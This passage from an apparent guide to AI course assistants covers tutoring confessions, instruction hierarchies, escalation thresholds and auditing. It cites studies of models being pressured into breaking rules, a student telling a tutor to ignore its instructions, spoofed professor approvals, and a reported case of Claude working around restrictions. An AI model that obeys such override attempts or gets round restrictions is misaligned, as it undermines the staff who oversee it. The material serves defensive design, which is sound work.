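Like the Groningen judge, an instructor's assistant could usefully look up each reference. It could then list the ones it finds and the ones it can't, and give the same list to the instructor and the student. It should look as hard for evidence that clears the student as for evidence against them. The student should also get the material in time to use it. In an earlier case where nobody disputed the fraud, the same Dutch court upheld the penalty but thought the university should preferably have shared its AI and plagiarism scans before the hearing (Raad van State, 2025).

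### A confession to the tutor

None of these cases involved a tutor reporting its own student. If a student mentions during tutoring that a friend wrote last week's assignment, the assistant could tell the instructor, or it could keep helping and tell no one.

Several considerations favor reporting a student who confesses to cheating. A confession, if true, is better evidence than a detector's score. Unreported cheating hurts honest students if the instructor grades on a curve, and many courses would expect a human teaching assistant who heard the confession to act on it. Reporting also leaves a person to decide whether the student cheated. Even Oklahoma's law against using AI as the primary basis for school discipline might allow an AI tutor to make a report that staff then investigated.

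But the assistant can easily misunderstand an apparent confession. It might be a joke, refer to part of a group project, or come from a roommate using the student's account. Suppose the assistant has 20,000 conversations in a term, 50 of which contain a real confession. If it recognises all 50 but mistakes 0.5% of the others for confessions, it sends staff about 150 reports, and about 100 of them are wrong. Each wrong report may lead to an uncomfortable meeting with an innocent student.

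Reporting would also mostly catch students who trusted the tutor. Careful cheaters won't mention it, and the rest will keep quiet once they hear a classmate got into trouble. After a term or two, the instructor might get few useful reports, while honest students would still worry about what they could safely ask.

A student who didn't do last week's work probably needs help with it, but might not ask an assistant that reports suspected cheating. Nobody seems to have measured how much reporting would deter students, but some already seem reluctant to involve staff. In the Michigan programming course, students rarely went to the instructor after an unhelpful AI hint, though slow replies may explain some of that. Some students also tested the limits of PeteChat, the Purdue tutor, with messages that could look suspicious. Reporting such messages would frighten students who were only finding out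 what the tutor would do.

Even if the assistant doesn't report the student's remark, the conversation may be logged, and an instructor who can open the logs may find it. The PeteChat team could classify those messages only because they had kept them. The assistant therefore can't guarantee confidentiality, even if it tells the student "this stays between us."

Before students start, a course should tell them what the system logs, who can read the logs, how long it keeps them, and whether staff may use them in an academic integrity case. This notice should appear next to the chat box, since few students will look for it in a privacy policy. It should also name anything the assistant reports, such as a threat to someone's safety. A clear notice will make some students more guarded, but it lets them choose what to reveal.

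Institutions' published rules seem to cover detectors and hearings in much more detail than confessions to an AI tutor, so the instructor who sets up the tutor may have to decide how it handles them. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* argues that institutions, rather than individual instructors, should agree on how to use detectors. Institutions should also agree on how tutors handle confessions. Otherwise a student could safely admit something to the chemistry tutor but be accused of cheating after telling the physics tutor the same thing.

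By default, the tutor probably shouldn't report past cheating. It can say that submitting a friend's work may break the course's rules, suggest talking to the instructor, and then teach the material the student missed. It shouldn't try to get the friend's name or a fuller confession. If the student asks whether anyone will find out, it should say truthfully who can read the log.

Staff also shouldn't search tutoring logs for confessions. If they already have other grounds for a case, they might reasonably ask for the relevant conversation, provided the student sees all of it too. The log may help the student. For example, a student who discussed three drafts with the tutor could use it to show how the essay developed. In another complaint that the OIA upheld, Times Higher Education reports, the university hadn't properly considered the student's essay planning and preparation, and it found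 no misconduct when it reconsidered the case.

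## Training an assistant to act, refuse or escalate

If a student with four extension days left asks for two, a course assistant should grant them. If a bereaved student with no days left asks for another week, the assistant should send the request to the instructor. If a student wants an essay raised from 58 to 65, the assistant should tell the student it won't change the mark and pass the student's argument to whoever can reconsider it.

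An instructor could write those answers down quickly, but training a model to give them is harder because the same message can need different responses, depending on what the instructor has authorised and how sure the assistant can be of the facts.

### Whose instructions count

Most course assistants run on a model already trained to give some people's instructions more weight than others'. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version dated 27 October, ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from the product's developer (here, the institution or instructor), then the user's instructions, and finally defaults that either the developer or the user can change. Quoted text, attached files and the output of software tools have no authority unless someone with authority grants it.

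In one of OpenAI's examples, a maths tutor has instructions to give hints instead of solutions, and a student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. The tutor should keep giving hints. In another, a shop hasn't authorised its assistant to offer free shipping, but a customer's saved preferences include a preferred sign-off and an instruction to give any shipping discount the customer asks for. The assistant should use the sign-off but still charge for shipping.

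Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out a similar order of trust. Claude should treat an operator roughly like a trusted manager and a user like a trusted adult member of the public, though neither unconditionally. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users but can't direct it to work against them. An instructor can therefore stop Claude from granting extensions, but by default Claude should still tell students that it can't help with one, so they can ask someone else.

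In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code to guide the development of its in-house models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. An assistant that isn't allowed to move a due date, for example, shouldn't get the same result by switching off the late penalty.

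### "The professor already agreed"

A student may tell a course assistant that the professor has already agreed to a Monday deadline. Anthropic's guidance for Claude covers a similar case. If a user's message includes unverified text that purports to come from the operator, Claude should be wary of trusting that text more than it trusts the user. Because the student can't grant an extension, the assistant can't treat the student's report of one as authorization.

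Pasting in the professor's email doesn't change this. Under both companies' rules, the assistant should consider instructions in a pasted email as information but doesn't have to obey them. It can still check whether the professor has already entered the extension and, if not, forward the email and ask for confirmation.

The assistant can be less careful when a student's claim would make it stricter. If a student writes that the professor wants them to get only hints, the assistant can comply, because the student could have asked for hints without citing the professor.

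An instructor can also have the assistant trust students more. Anthropic lets operators tell Claude to believe what users say about their occupation, and an instructor could similarly tell the assistant to believe students who say they have an agreed extension of up to two days. This may be sensible in a seminar of 12, since the instructor would probably notice a false claim.

Two situations are easy to get wrong when setting up an assistant:

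- *The professor uses the student chat.* For Anthropic, a person's role in the conversation determines whether they count as operator or user. A professor who opens the students' chat window and types "give Sam until Monday" is a user there, and the assistant has no way to tell them from a student pretending to be the professor. Instructors need a separate, authenticated place to give instructions.
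- *The university and the instructor disagree.* Both may write instructions at the operator's level. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction at the same level replaces an earlier one, so an instructor's line could displace a university rule by accident. The university should state which of its rules instructors can't change.

OpenAI also requires an assistant to stay within its agreed scope, even when stepping outside seems to be in the user's best interest. The assistant should explain the problem and ask for approval. The bereaved student's request should be handled in much the same way. But OpenAI warns against scopes so narrow that people have to confirm trivial actions, because they may start confirming everything automatically. An instructor who must approve every two-day extension would probably soon stop reading the requests.

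These documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match what its document describes. The documents also don't set a numerical threshold for how sure a course assistant should be before it acts.

### Deriving the escalation threshold

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), by two of the researchers behind the flour experiment, works out that number for a simple case. A model has made a prediction and must either act on it or escalate. Escalating costs *c_l*, the value of the reviewer's time. Acting costs nothing if the prediction is right and *c_w* if it is wrong.

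If the model has a chance *p* of being right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c_w*. It should escalate when review is cheaper:

*c_l* < (1 − *p*) × *c_w*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *c_l*/*c_w*

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so an instructor can measure them in any unit, such as minutes of someone's time.

Suppose the syllabus lists Friday as a deadline, but an announcement lists Monday. A reply from the instructor takes 4 minutes. The instructor considers a wrong date, with the late penalty and complaint that follow, as bad as losing 100 minutes. The assistant should therefore answer only if its confidence in the date is above 1 − 4/100 = 0.96. If it is 90% sure, answering has an expected loss of 10 minutes, which is more than the 4 minutes for a reply, so it should escalate. At 98%, the expected loss is 2 minutes,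 so it should answer.

When a student asks which recording covers a topic, review still takes 4 minutes, but a wrong answer wastes only 10. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. An assistant that is 70% sure should answer, ideally adding that it might be wrong.

In this model the right answer is whatever the person prefers, so the person is never wrong. Course staff do make mistakes when they review an AI's work. The following extension isn't in the paper. Suppose the reviewer is wrong with probability *e*, and that their mistakes cost as much as the assistant's. Escalating then costs *c_l* + *e* × *c_w*, and the threshold becomes:

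1 − *e* − *c_l*/*c_w*

If staff are wrong 10% of the time, the confidence needed to answer about the conflicting deadlines falls from 0.96 to 0.86. An assistant that is 90% sure should now answer, because the expected loss from answering is still 10, while the expected loss from escalating is 4 + 10 = 14.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for a small model that can hand a problem to a stronger one. At the final step, the threshold is the stronger model's chance of being right minus the ratio of the penalty for handing over to the penalty for an error.

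Here *e* is the staff's error rate on only the questions the assistant would escalate. If staff get 30% of those wrong, the threshold drops to 0.66.

### What eight models did

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The main tasks came from records of human decisions, such as whether guests cancelled hotel bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, and which of two films someone preferred. Most prompts included a simple rule and its accuracy, for example that applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved 91% of the time. The model made a prediction, and the researchers then asked it whether to act on the prediction or escalate.

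For each model, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This *implicit threshold* was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two models it was over 100%, so the fitted trend implies they would escalate more than half the time even if they were always right. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious.

The prompts for this part of the experiment didn't mention costs, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But an instructor who switches models could go from an assistant that rarely asks for help to one that constantly does, even with the same instructions.

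The researchers also removed the accuracy figure and used each model's escalation rate to infer the model's estimate of its own accuracy. Models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

An assistant that overestimates its accuracy effectively lowers its threshold for answering by the same amount. If it overestimates by ten points, it will treat a 90% chance of being right as certainty. In the example of the conflicting deadlines, it would answer at an expected loss of 10, when referring the question to the instructor would have meant a loss of only 4.

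The researchers then tried to correct two of the models, using a case where an error counted as four times as bad as a review. A model should therefore act without review only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often each model made the better choice by this measure.

| What the researchers changed | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the model the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
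| Gave it more room to reason | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling a model the costs helps mainly when it also reasons about them. Even with both changes, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

### The missing accuracy figure

Fine-tuning worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations. For example, if the stated accuracy is 91% and an error is 20 times as bad as a review, the model multiplies the 9% error rate by 20. The result, 1.8, is greater than the 1 assigned to a review, so the model escalates. After training, the model made the right choice 98% to 100% of the time, including 100% on the film task, which the researchers had left out of the training.

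That shows the model could learn to find a number in a prompt and compare two costs. One line of ordinary code can do the comparison. Knowing the number is harder, and here the prompt supplied it.

When the researchers left out the accuracy figure on two of the tasks, the share of right choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% overstates the model's ability because it includes very high and very low cost ratios, where a rough guess is good enough. When an error cost four times as much as a review, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

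In a course, the assistant has to estimate its own chance of being right, such as the 91% for the lab report. If its estimate were always around 80%, it would escalate every question with a threshold of 0.96 and answer every question with a threshold of 0.6. Its decisions would depend only on the threshold, regardless of the evidence about the particular question.

Asking a model the same question many times and measuring how often its answers agree can give a better estimate of how likely it is to be right. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models that answered each question 20 times. Agreement was a useful guide on maths problems but a poor one on medical exam questions. Even when all the answers agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time and another 68%. Agreement would also be misleading if a course assistant had an outdated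 syllabus, because the assistant could give the same wrong date 20 times.

Staff can instead check past answers and calculate the assistant's accuracy on each kind of question. Suppose they check 200 answers about due dates and find four errors. The estimated accuracy is 98%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 95% to 99.5%, so they can't be sure the true accuracy exceeds 96%. Rarer questions, such as those about conflicting documents, would take much longer to assess.

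Staff also need to check some answers that the assistant didn't escalate. In the system Saketos and colleagues studied, a person sees only the escalated cases, so only those cases show whether the model was right. If the first few answers of some kind are correct by chance, the system may overestimate its accuracy and stop escalating that kind of question. It then gets no reviews that could correct the estimate. The researchers' method avoids this by assuming low accuracy until enough reviews show otherwise. A course assistant that did the same would escalate many questions in the first weeks.

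### When asking for help makes no difference

Even a perfect estimate of *p* doesn't show whether escalation will help. Suppose an assistant has a 50% chance of being right about each of two questions. One student asks which of two published deadlines is current, and the instructor knows. Another asks whether the final exam will include a question on chapter 9, but the instructor hasn't written the exam yet. Escalating the first question gets the student an answer, while escalating the second only delays an "I don't know yet" that the assistant could have given at once.

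Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured this problem with AI agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. They returned an agent to the same point in a task several times and tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. When a monitor put the risk of failure above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of situations and quitting was best in 48%, so the risk score couldn't distinguish situations that called for handing over from those that called for quitting.

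Adjusting the agent's confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions based on it. The adjustment changed the scores but left the situations in the same order, so any cut-off still grouped together cases that needed different treatment.

Training the monitor on the results of handing over worked better than training it on whether the agent would fail. With everything else the same, this cut the average loss compared with the best available action from 0.513 to 0.094. In a further test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took over when asked. A controller trained on the results of handing over handed over 35% of the tasks, and 45% succeeded. A system that reacted to the risk of failure handed over 48%, and 37% succeeded.

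The gains were much smaller on two reasoning benchmarks, and none of these tests involved handing a problem to a person. A course can still use the same idea. Staff could record whether their reply changed the assistant's answer or settled something it couldn't, and not only whether the assistant was wrong. After a term, the department would know which kinds of question are worth escalating.

The extended threshold can represent this if *e* varies with the question. For the conflicting deadlines, *e* is close to zero because the instructor knows the answer. For the unwritten exam, the instructor may be no better than the assistant at predicting the contents, so escalating would delay the answer without improving it.

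### When reviewers have a queue

Escalating one question can also delay others. Saketos and colleagues replace the cost of a review with the *marginal cost of deferral*, which includes the extra waiting that a new case causes. The threshold is then 1 minus the ratio of this cost to the cost of an error, and it falls as the queue gets longer.

If the instructor's queue is empty and the penalty for a review is 4, as before, the threshold for the conflicting deadlines is 0.96. On the night before a deadline, with 30 requests waiting, the penalty for one more review might be 20, including the delay to other students. The threshold then falls to 0.80, so the assistant should answer some questions that it would have escalated on a quiet day.

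This is efficient if the harm from an error stays the same, but it may not. A student who gets a wrong date two weeks before a deadline has time to notice the mistake, but a student who gets it the night before does not. If the harm from an error doubles to 200, the threshold goes back up to 0.90. An assistant that adjusts for the queue but not for the approaching deadline would be least careful when its mistakes did the most harm.

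A course can often shorten the instructor's queue of questions. If 30 students ask about the same conflicting deadline, the assistant should combine their questions into one. The instructor then spends 4 minutes answering all 30 students, and the assistant can post the answer for the rest of the class.

In the researchers' model, when the queue is full, the system can't defer any more cases and has to rely on the AI's answer. That may be acceptable for a question about a lecture recording, but a course must never handle the bereaved student's request this way, because an instructor being busy doesn't give the assistant permission to decide.

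### Why authority has to come first

The threshold formula assumes the assistant is allowed to act. With a threshold of 0.96, an assistant that was 99% sure of the instructor's approval would grant the bereaved student's extra week, even though it had no authority to do so.

An overconfident model may act without authority even when the penalty for error is very high. If the instructor sets the penalty for an unauthorised extension at 10,000, the threshold is 0.9996, and the model's confidence may still exceed it. A long queue or a high *e* would lower the threshold. The assistant should therefore check its authority first, and use the threshold only for decisions it may make. If no member of staff could properly grant a request, such as when a student asks to see a classmate's marks, the assistant should refuse and explain why rather than escalate.

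DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju note that they tested only yes-or-no predictions and assumed fixed, known costs. In a course, escalation takes staff time and also makes the student wait. An instructor who counts only staff time in *c_l* will underestimate the cost of escalation because it leaves out the student's wait.

### A training set for the six cases

An instructor or university could fine-tune a model to check whether it has the authority to act before it considers how confident it is. The main risk is that the model learns to respond to the topic of a message instead. If every example about a death ends in escalation, the model may escalate whenever someone mentions a death, even after the instructor has approved the extension. Pairs of examples can prevent this. In each pair below, the student's message is the same and only the assistant's authority differs.

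| Student's message | The assistant has authority | Someone else has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Asks when the lab report is due | The instructor lets it answer questions about dates. It gives the date and the source. | The department is rescheduling work and has reserved these questions for its office. It forwards the question. |
| Asks for two of their remaining extension days | It may apply the allowance. It grants the days. | Only staff may apply the allowance. It sends them the request and the number of days left. |
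| Asks for a week after their father's death, with no days left | The instructor has already approved the week in the course settings. It enters the new date. | Only the instructor may approve exceptions. It sends the request at once. |
| Points out that rubric scores total 78, not 68 | It may correct sums, and the records show no penalty. It corrects the mark. | Only staff may change marks. It sends them both totals. |
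| Argues that an essay deserved a higher mark | The instructor has re-marked the essay and told it to enter the new mark. It does so. | Only the instructor may judge the essay. It passes on the student's argument without suggesting a mark. |
| Mentions that a friend wrote last week's work | The institution requires such reports and has told students so. It reports the exact words and tells the student. | The institution hasn't authorised reports. It keeps tutoring and reports nothing. |

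The last pair fits OpenAI's rule that a model shouldn't take it upon itself to enforce laws or morality. The assistant needs an instruction from the institution, not just its own suspicion, before it reports a student.

Other pairs could teach the model to respond differently depending on where an instruction comes from. The assistant should change the deadline if "Sam has until Monday" appears in the instructor's settings, but request confirmation if it appears in Sam's own message or in an email that Sam pastes. Some pairs should also have the same outcome despite different wording, so that the model treats a student who asks in one flat sentence the same as one who pleads.

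The examples should vary the assistant's confidence separately from its authority. Each case then has four versions, and the assistant should make the requested change, answer or report only in the version where it has the authority and is sure enough. With ten wordings of each version, the six cases would produce 240 examples. Some should leave out the accuracy figure and treat escalation as the correct response, to discourage the assistant from making up a figure.

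Every example should include a short reason, since training on people's explanations made GPT-4o much less rigid about exceptions. For the bereaved student, the reason could be "The allowance is used up, and only the instructor can approve more time, so I'm sending this to them." The reason shouldn't mention how likely the instructor is to agree, because that doesn't affect who decides.

Nobody seems to have tested a training set like this. A department could leave one of the six cases out of training and see whether the model handles it correctly. If it does, it has probably learned something about authority in general, but if it fails, it may have memorised the other five. Even a model that passes could make a mistake on an unusual message, so the course software still needs to limit what the model can do.

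### What to write when escalating

The training examples also need good escalation messages. The instructor should be able to decide without reopening the whole conversation, and the student shouldn't have to explain a death twice. For the bereaved student, the assistant could write to the instructor:

> Sam Lee is asking for seven more days on Essay 2, which is due at midnight tonight. Sam's father died on Tuesday. Sam has no extension days left, so I can't approve this. I haven't asked for evidence. I've told Sam that you have the request and that the deadline hasn't changed yet. Sam's original message is below.

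The message puts the time limit near the top, because an instructor who glances at a phone on Friday night needs to see it. It separates the number of days left, which the assistant checked, from what the assistant is only relaying. It leaves out a recommendation because a recommendation could sway the instructor. It also records what the student already knows, so the instructor can correct it.

The student should get a message too:

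> I'm so sorry about your father. I've sent your request for seven more days to your instructor, because only they can approve it. You don't need to send anything else now. Your deadline is still midnight tonight unless they change it, and I'll let you know as soon as they reply.

If the department suspends late penalties while a request is pending, the assistant should tell the student, who may otherwise worry about missing the deadline.

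When the assistant escalates because it is unsure, it can write a much shorter message. For example, it could ask, "The syllabus lists Essay 2 as due on Friday 9 October, but your announcement of 2 October gives Monday 12 October. Which is right?" The instructor then has one question to answer. If the assistant wrote only "a student has a question about deadlines", the instructor would have to find the conflict again, and the review would take longer than the 4 minutes assumed in setting the threshold.

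## Auditing an assistant's decisions

Before a course assistant goes live, someone should log in with its account and try to change a grade. The course website should reject the attempt. An assistant without write access to the gradebook can't change a grade, regardless of how it was trained or what a student says to it.

Training alone can't ensure that an assistant will respect its restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude worked around restrictions during testing and everyday use.

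### Permissions

The assistant needs its own account, because an assistant running under an instructor's account can do almost anything the instructor can. If its job is to answer questions and apply an allowance of extra days, its account should be able to read due dates, announcements and the current student's remaining extra days, and call the function that applies the extension rule. It should not be able to edit due dates in any other way, switch off late penalties, or see other students' records.

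The tester should send the forbidden commands directly to the course website. If the tester asks for a higher grade in the chat window and the model refuses, that shows only that it declined that particular wording.

Permissions can't prevent wrong dates or discouraging replies, so staff have to look for those in conversations.

### Test conversations

The 132 customer-service cases that Deng and colleagues used are a good model for a test set because they include requests without an easy answer. In 12 of them, the customer remembers a fact differently from the records, and in 10, the agent must check the customer's identity before acting. Course staff could write similar cases about a student who miscounts their remaining days or asks about a classmate's extension.

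Two staff members should separately write down the right outcome for each case before anyone runs the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks it examined from τ-Bench, the forerunner of the simulated-customer test τ²-Bench. Some official answers broke the airline's own policy. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that models completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Course staff with a bad answer key could reject a good assistant, or train it to repeat the key's mistakes.

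The test should also cover the rule for when a person steps in. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets a reliability target for the AI and its human reviewers together. It uses one batch of cases to find the cheapest review rule that meets the target, then freezes the rule and tests it on unused cases. A department that changes its rule after seeing the final results needs new cases to test it again.

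One example is an audit of medical records, with 16 AI systems and 750 cases. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time by itself and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. At those rates, staff would have to read about 48 more of every 500 student requests with GPT-5.4. A target of 76% would be far too low for deadlines, but the comparison shows why a department shouldn't choose a model by its accuracy alone.

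Staff can also test whether asking the assistant to double-check its decisions helps. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents that had given a rule-breaking answer often corrected it when neutrally asked to double-check. Agents that had followed the rules generally kept their answers 80% to 100% of the time when asked the same question. The pattern was reversed for one model, GLM, so asking it to double-check would have done harm.

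### What the log should hold

Once students start using the assistant, staff need a record of each decision it makes, such as whether to give two more days on a lab report to a student who asks on Thursday.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The request | "Any chance I could hand the lab in on Sunday?" Student confirmed: two days, Lab Report 3 |
| The rule applied | Extension policy, version of 1 September: six days a term, at most two per assignment |
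| The facts relied on | Deadline Friday 17:00, four days left, both from course records at 21:15 on Thursday |
| The action | Deadline moved to Sunday 17:00, two days left |
| The person responsible | The instructor who published the policy |
| The outcome of any appeal | No appeal |

The log should record which version of a rule the assistant applied, because staff may change the policy in week six and then get an appeal about a decision from week three. For the same reason, it should identify the model and keep the instructions the model was following. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an auditor needs to see all of an agent's instructions to tell whether it broke them.

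Ordinary code should write each log entry, since a model might record an extension that the course website never made. The code should also log failed attempts. If the assistant tries 40 times to open the gradebook and is blocked each time, the permissions have worked, but someone should find out why it keeps trying. The log should also include requests that students abandon, because they won't appear in any count of refusals or appeals.

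### Privacy and how long to keep records

A log of students' conversations with the assistant will mention deaths, illnesses and perhaps cheating. Most people who need to know that a deadline moved don't need to know why. A course can therefore store a short record of each decision separately and let only a few named people open the conversations.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend that companies both anonymise logs and restrict access to them when sharing them with independent evaluators. A department can do the same for its auditors, but removing names doesn't always hide who wrote something. In a seminar of 12, for example, everyone may know whose father died on Tuesday. Auditors who happen to find a confession of cheating shouldn't use it to start a case.

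No single retention period suits every institution. The GDPR, for example, sets no fixed number of months but requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. A reasonable approach is to delete conversations once the deadlines for appeals and outside complaints have passed, and to keep decision records for as long as the institution keeps records of extensions granted by staff. The retention period should start when students get their final marks, because a student may only then discover that a wrong date lowered their mark by 15%. Deletion should wait until any open appeal is resolved. The institution can keep totals indefinitely if they can't identify anyone.

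### Counting mistakes

A single accuracy figure would hide most of what a department needs to know, so it should count several kinds of mistake:

- *Wrongful grant*: the assistant gives a student something that the rules or its authority don't allow.
- *Wrongful refusal*: it turns down a request that the student was entitled to, or that only staff could refuse.
- *Missed escalation*: it keeps a case that it should have sent to a person.
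- *Needless escalation*: it sends staff a case that it had the authority and the information to settle.
- *Overturned decision*: a person changes the result after an appeal or a review.

One case can count as two errors. If the assistant decides by itself to grant the bereaved student an extra week, that is both a wrongful grant and a missed escalation.

How serious an assistant's errors look depends on the denominator as well as the count. Suppose students make 500 requests, of which 400 clearly fit the rules and 100 need a person. The assistant sends staff 90 of the 100, along with 40 of the 400. The ten escalations it missed are only 2% of all requests, but they are 10% of the requests that needed a person. The 40 needless escalations are 10% of the clear requests and 31% of the instructor's queue.

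The number of overturned decisions is the easiest measure to collect, but also the easiest to misread, because it can rise with the number of review requests even if marking hasn't got worse. In Texas, reviewers corrected about twice as many school test scores in 2026 as in 2025, but requests for review tripled. By Menchaca's figures, the share that succeeded fell from roughly 31% to 21%. The director of a Texas school accountability centre attributed the extra requests to more districts knowing about the process.

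### Breaches caused by persuasion

A wrongful grant can come from a bad lookup or from a student who wore the assistant down, and the two need different repairs. Kirgis and colleagues wrote a procedure for telling them apart, which an AI judge applies to each conversation. Adapted to a course, it goes like this:

1. Find the written rule that covers the request. If there isn't one, stop.
2. Check whether the student asked for something that the rule forbids and pushed for it, for instance by requesting an exception, giving a justification or asking again after a refusal.
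3. Compare the assistant's final action with the rule. If it correctly refused or passed the case to a person, stop.
4. Check whether the breach came after the pushing and gave the student what they had pushed for.
5. Count it as persuasion only if all of this is true, and cite the rule, the student's messages and the action.

If the assistant misreads an allowance and grants a week's extension on the first request, the lookup needs fixing. If it refuses twice and grants the extension after the third message, the model shouldn't be making that decision. An audit can't prove that the pleading caused the breach, because the assistant might have granted the extension anyway. Staff can check by sending the same request without the pleading.

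Kirgis and colleagues applied this to 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer had instructions to push for something forbidden. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on completing tasks reliably, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to be talked into breaking a rule. Both models are old, but a department comparing newer ones could still easily miss such a difference if it looked only at completed tasks.

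AI judges also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues used them to look for the 25 faulty tasks in a set of 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 found 23 but also flagged 12 sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 but wrongly flagged nine. Judges may do better or worse at spotting persuasion than at spotting faulty test questions. Human reviewers disagreed on some tasks too. A team at Amazon that had checked the same 50 reached the same conclusion as Kirgis and colleagues on 41.

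For rare and serious breaches, a judge that flags too much is more useful than one that flags too little. Staff can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but they will probably never see a breach that the judge missed.

### Splitting a policy into yes-or-no checks

An AI judge that reads a whole policy at once can overlook a clause. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, describe a system from the company Plurai that splits the policy into narrow questions, most of them answerable with yes or no. For a course's policy on exceptions, the questions might be:

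- Did the student ask for more time than the allowance permits?
- Did the assistant send the request to staff?
- Did it tell the student that the deadline hadn't changed yet?

A cheap model answers each question, and ordinary code does any counting and combines the answers into a verdict. If the verdict is wrong, staff can see which answer caused it.

A stronger model writes the questions that serve as checks. It then invents conversations where the checks and the policy might give different results, and revises the checks when they do. Another copy of the model labels each conversation using the full policy, so if that copy misreads the policy, its mistake could end up in the checks.

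One of the researchers' tests closely resembles a problem courses face. A support agent had to transfer a customer to a human if, and only if, the customer had raised the same unresolved issue at least three times. The researchers tested whether the checks could determine if the agent had followed this rule in each of 286 conversations.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, given the whole policy | 56% |
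| GPT-5.4 nano, with SCOPE's checks | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with SCOPE's checks | 91% |
| GPT-5.5, given the whole policy | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the whole policy | 78% |

SCOPE wasn't the best method in every comparison. A rival system, AFlow, reached 86% with GPT-5.4 nano. The policy was also fairly mechanical, and a rule such as "escalate if the student seems to be in serious trouble" would be harder to split up.

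Even 91% accuracy is less useful in a course where mistakes are rare than in the test, where the agent had made a mistake in about half of the conversations. Suppose an assistant makes mistakes in 20 of 2,000 conversations, and the checks are right 91% of the time on good and bad conversations alike. The checks would catch about 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 178 others. Staff would have about 196 conversations to read instead of 2,000, but a department that reported all 196 as violations would overstate the true number almost tenfold.

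*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests two ways to test a judge before trusting it. *Sensitivity* is how often the judge lowers its score when someone makes the output worse. *Stability* is how little the score moves when someone rewords the output without changing its quality. A course could take a correct conversation, edit it so that the assistant grants a week's extension that the rules forbid, and check that the judge lowers its score. It could then reword the original and check that the verdict stays the same.

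I would be more careful with automatic scores for tone or helpfulness.

Ryan and colleagues built such scores for five tasks, including travel planning. Even the best scores correlated only modestly with people's ratings. The rank correlations ranged from about 0.15 to 0.38, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### What 300 clean conversations show

People should also read conversations that no software has flagged. Suppose staff read 300 of a term's 2,000 conversations, chosen at random, and find no violations. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 clean conversations would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, then, the true rate could still be about 1%, which is 20 conversations in 2,000. (The exact limit is nearer 18, because the sample covers a fair share of the total.)

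One violation in the 300 conversations would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that readers notice every violation. If they notice only 80%, then even after they find none in the sample, there could be up to about 25 bad conversations overall instead of 20.

Reading conversations at random is a poor way to find rare, serious errors. To bring the upper limit on their rate down to 0.1%, staff would have to read about 3,000 conversations without finding one, but the course has only 2,000. Staff also learn little about unusual requests this way. If 40 of the 2,000 conversations involve exceptions, a random sample of 300 will include about six.

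The department should therefore check every changed deadline and every conversation about an exception. Code can compare the deadlines with the rule and each student's remaining days, and staff can read all 40 conversations. Staff can then use the random sample to find mistakes that nobody thought to look for.

### Paired tests

An assistant can apply the rules correctly on average and still treat some students worse. To check for this, staff can send it the same request twice from a test course, changing only the student's name, fluency or tone, and compare the results.

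Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested language models' marking for bias. They wrote answers to 60 questions in maths, programming and essay writing, and made three altered versions of each answer while trying to keep the content the same. Two open models then marked all the versions out of 10, with instructions to ignore grammar and style. The table shows how many marks the altered essays lost on average.

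| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In maths and programming, the changes made little difference. Both models are old, and rewriting an essay without weakening its argument is harder than rewriting the steps of an equation. A department that runs this test should ask someone who doesn't know its purpose to confirm that the two versions make the same points. The result still suggests that an instruction to ignore style isn't enough.

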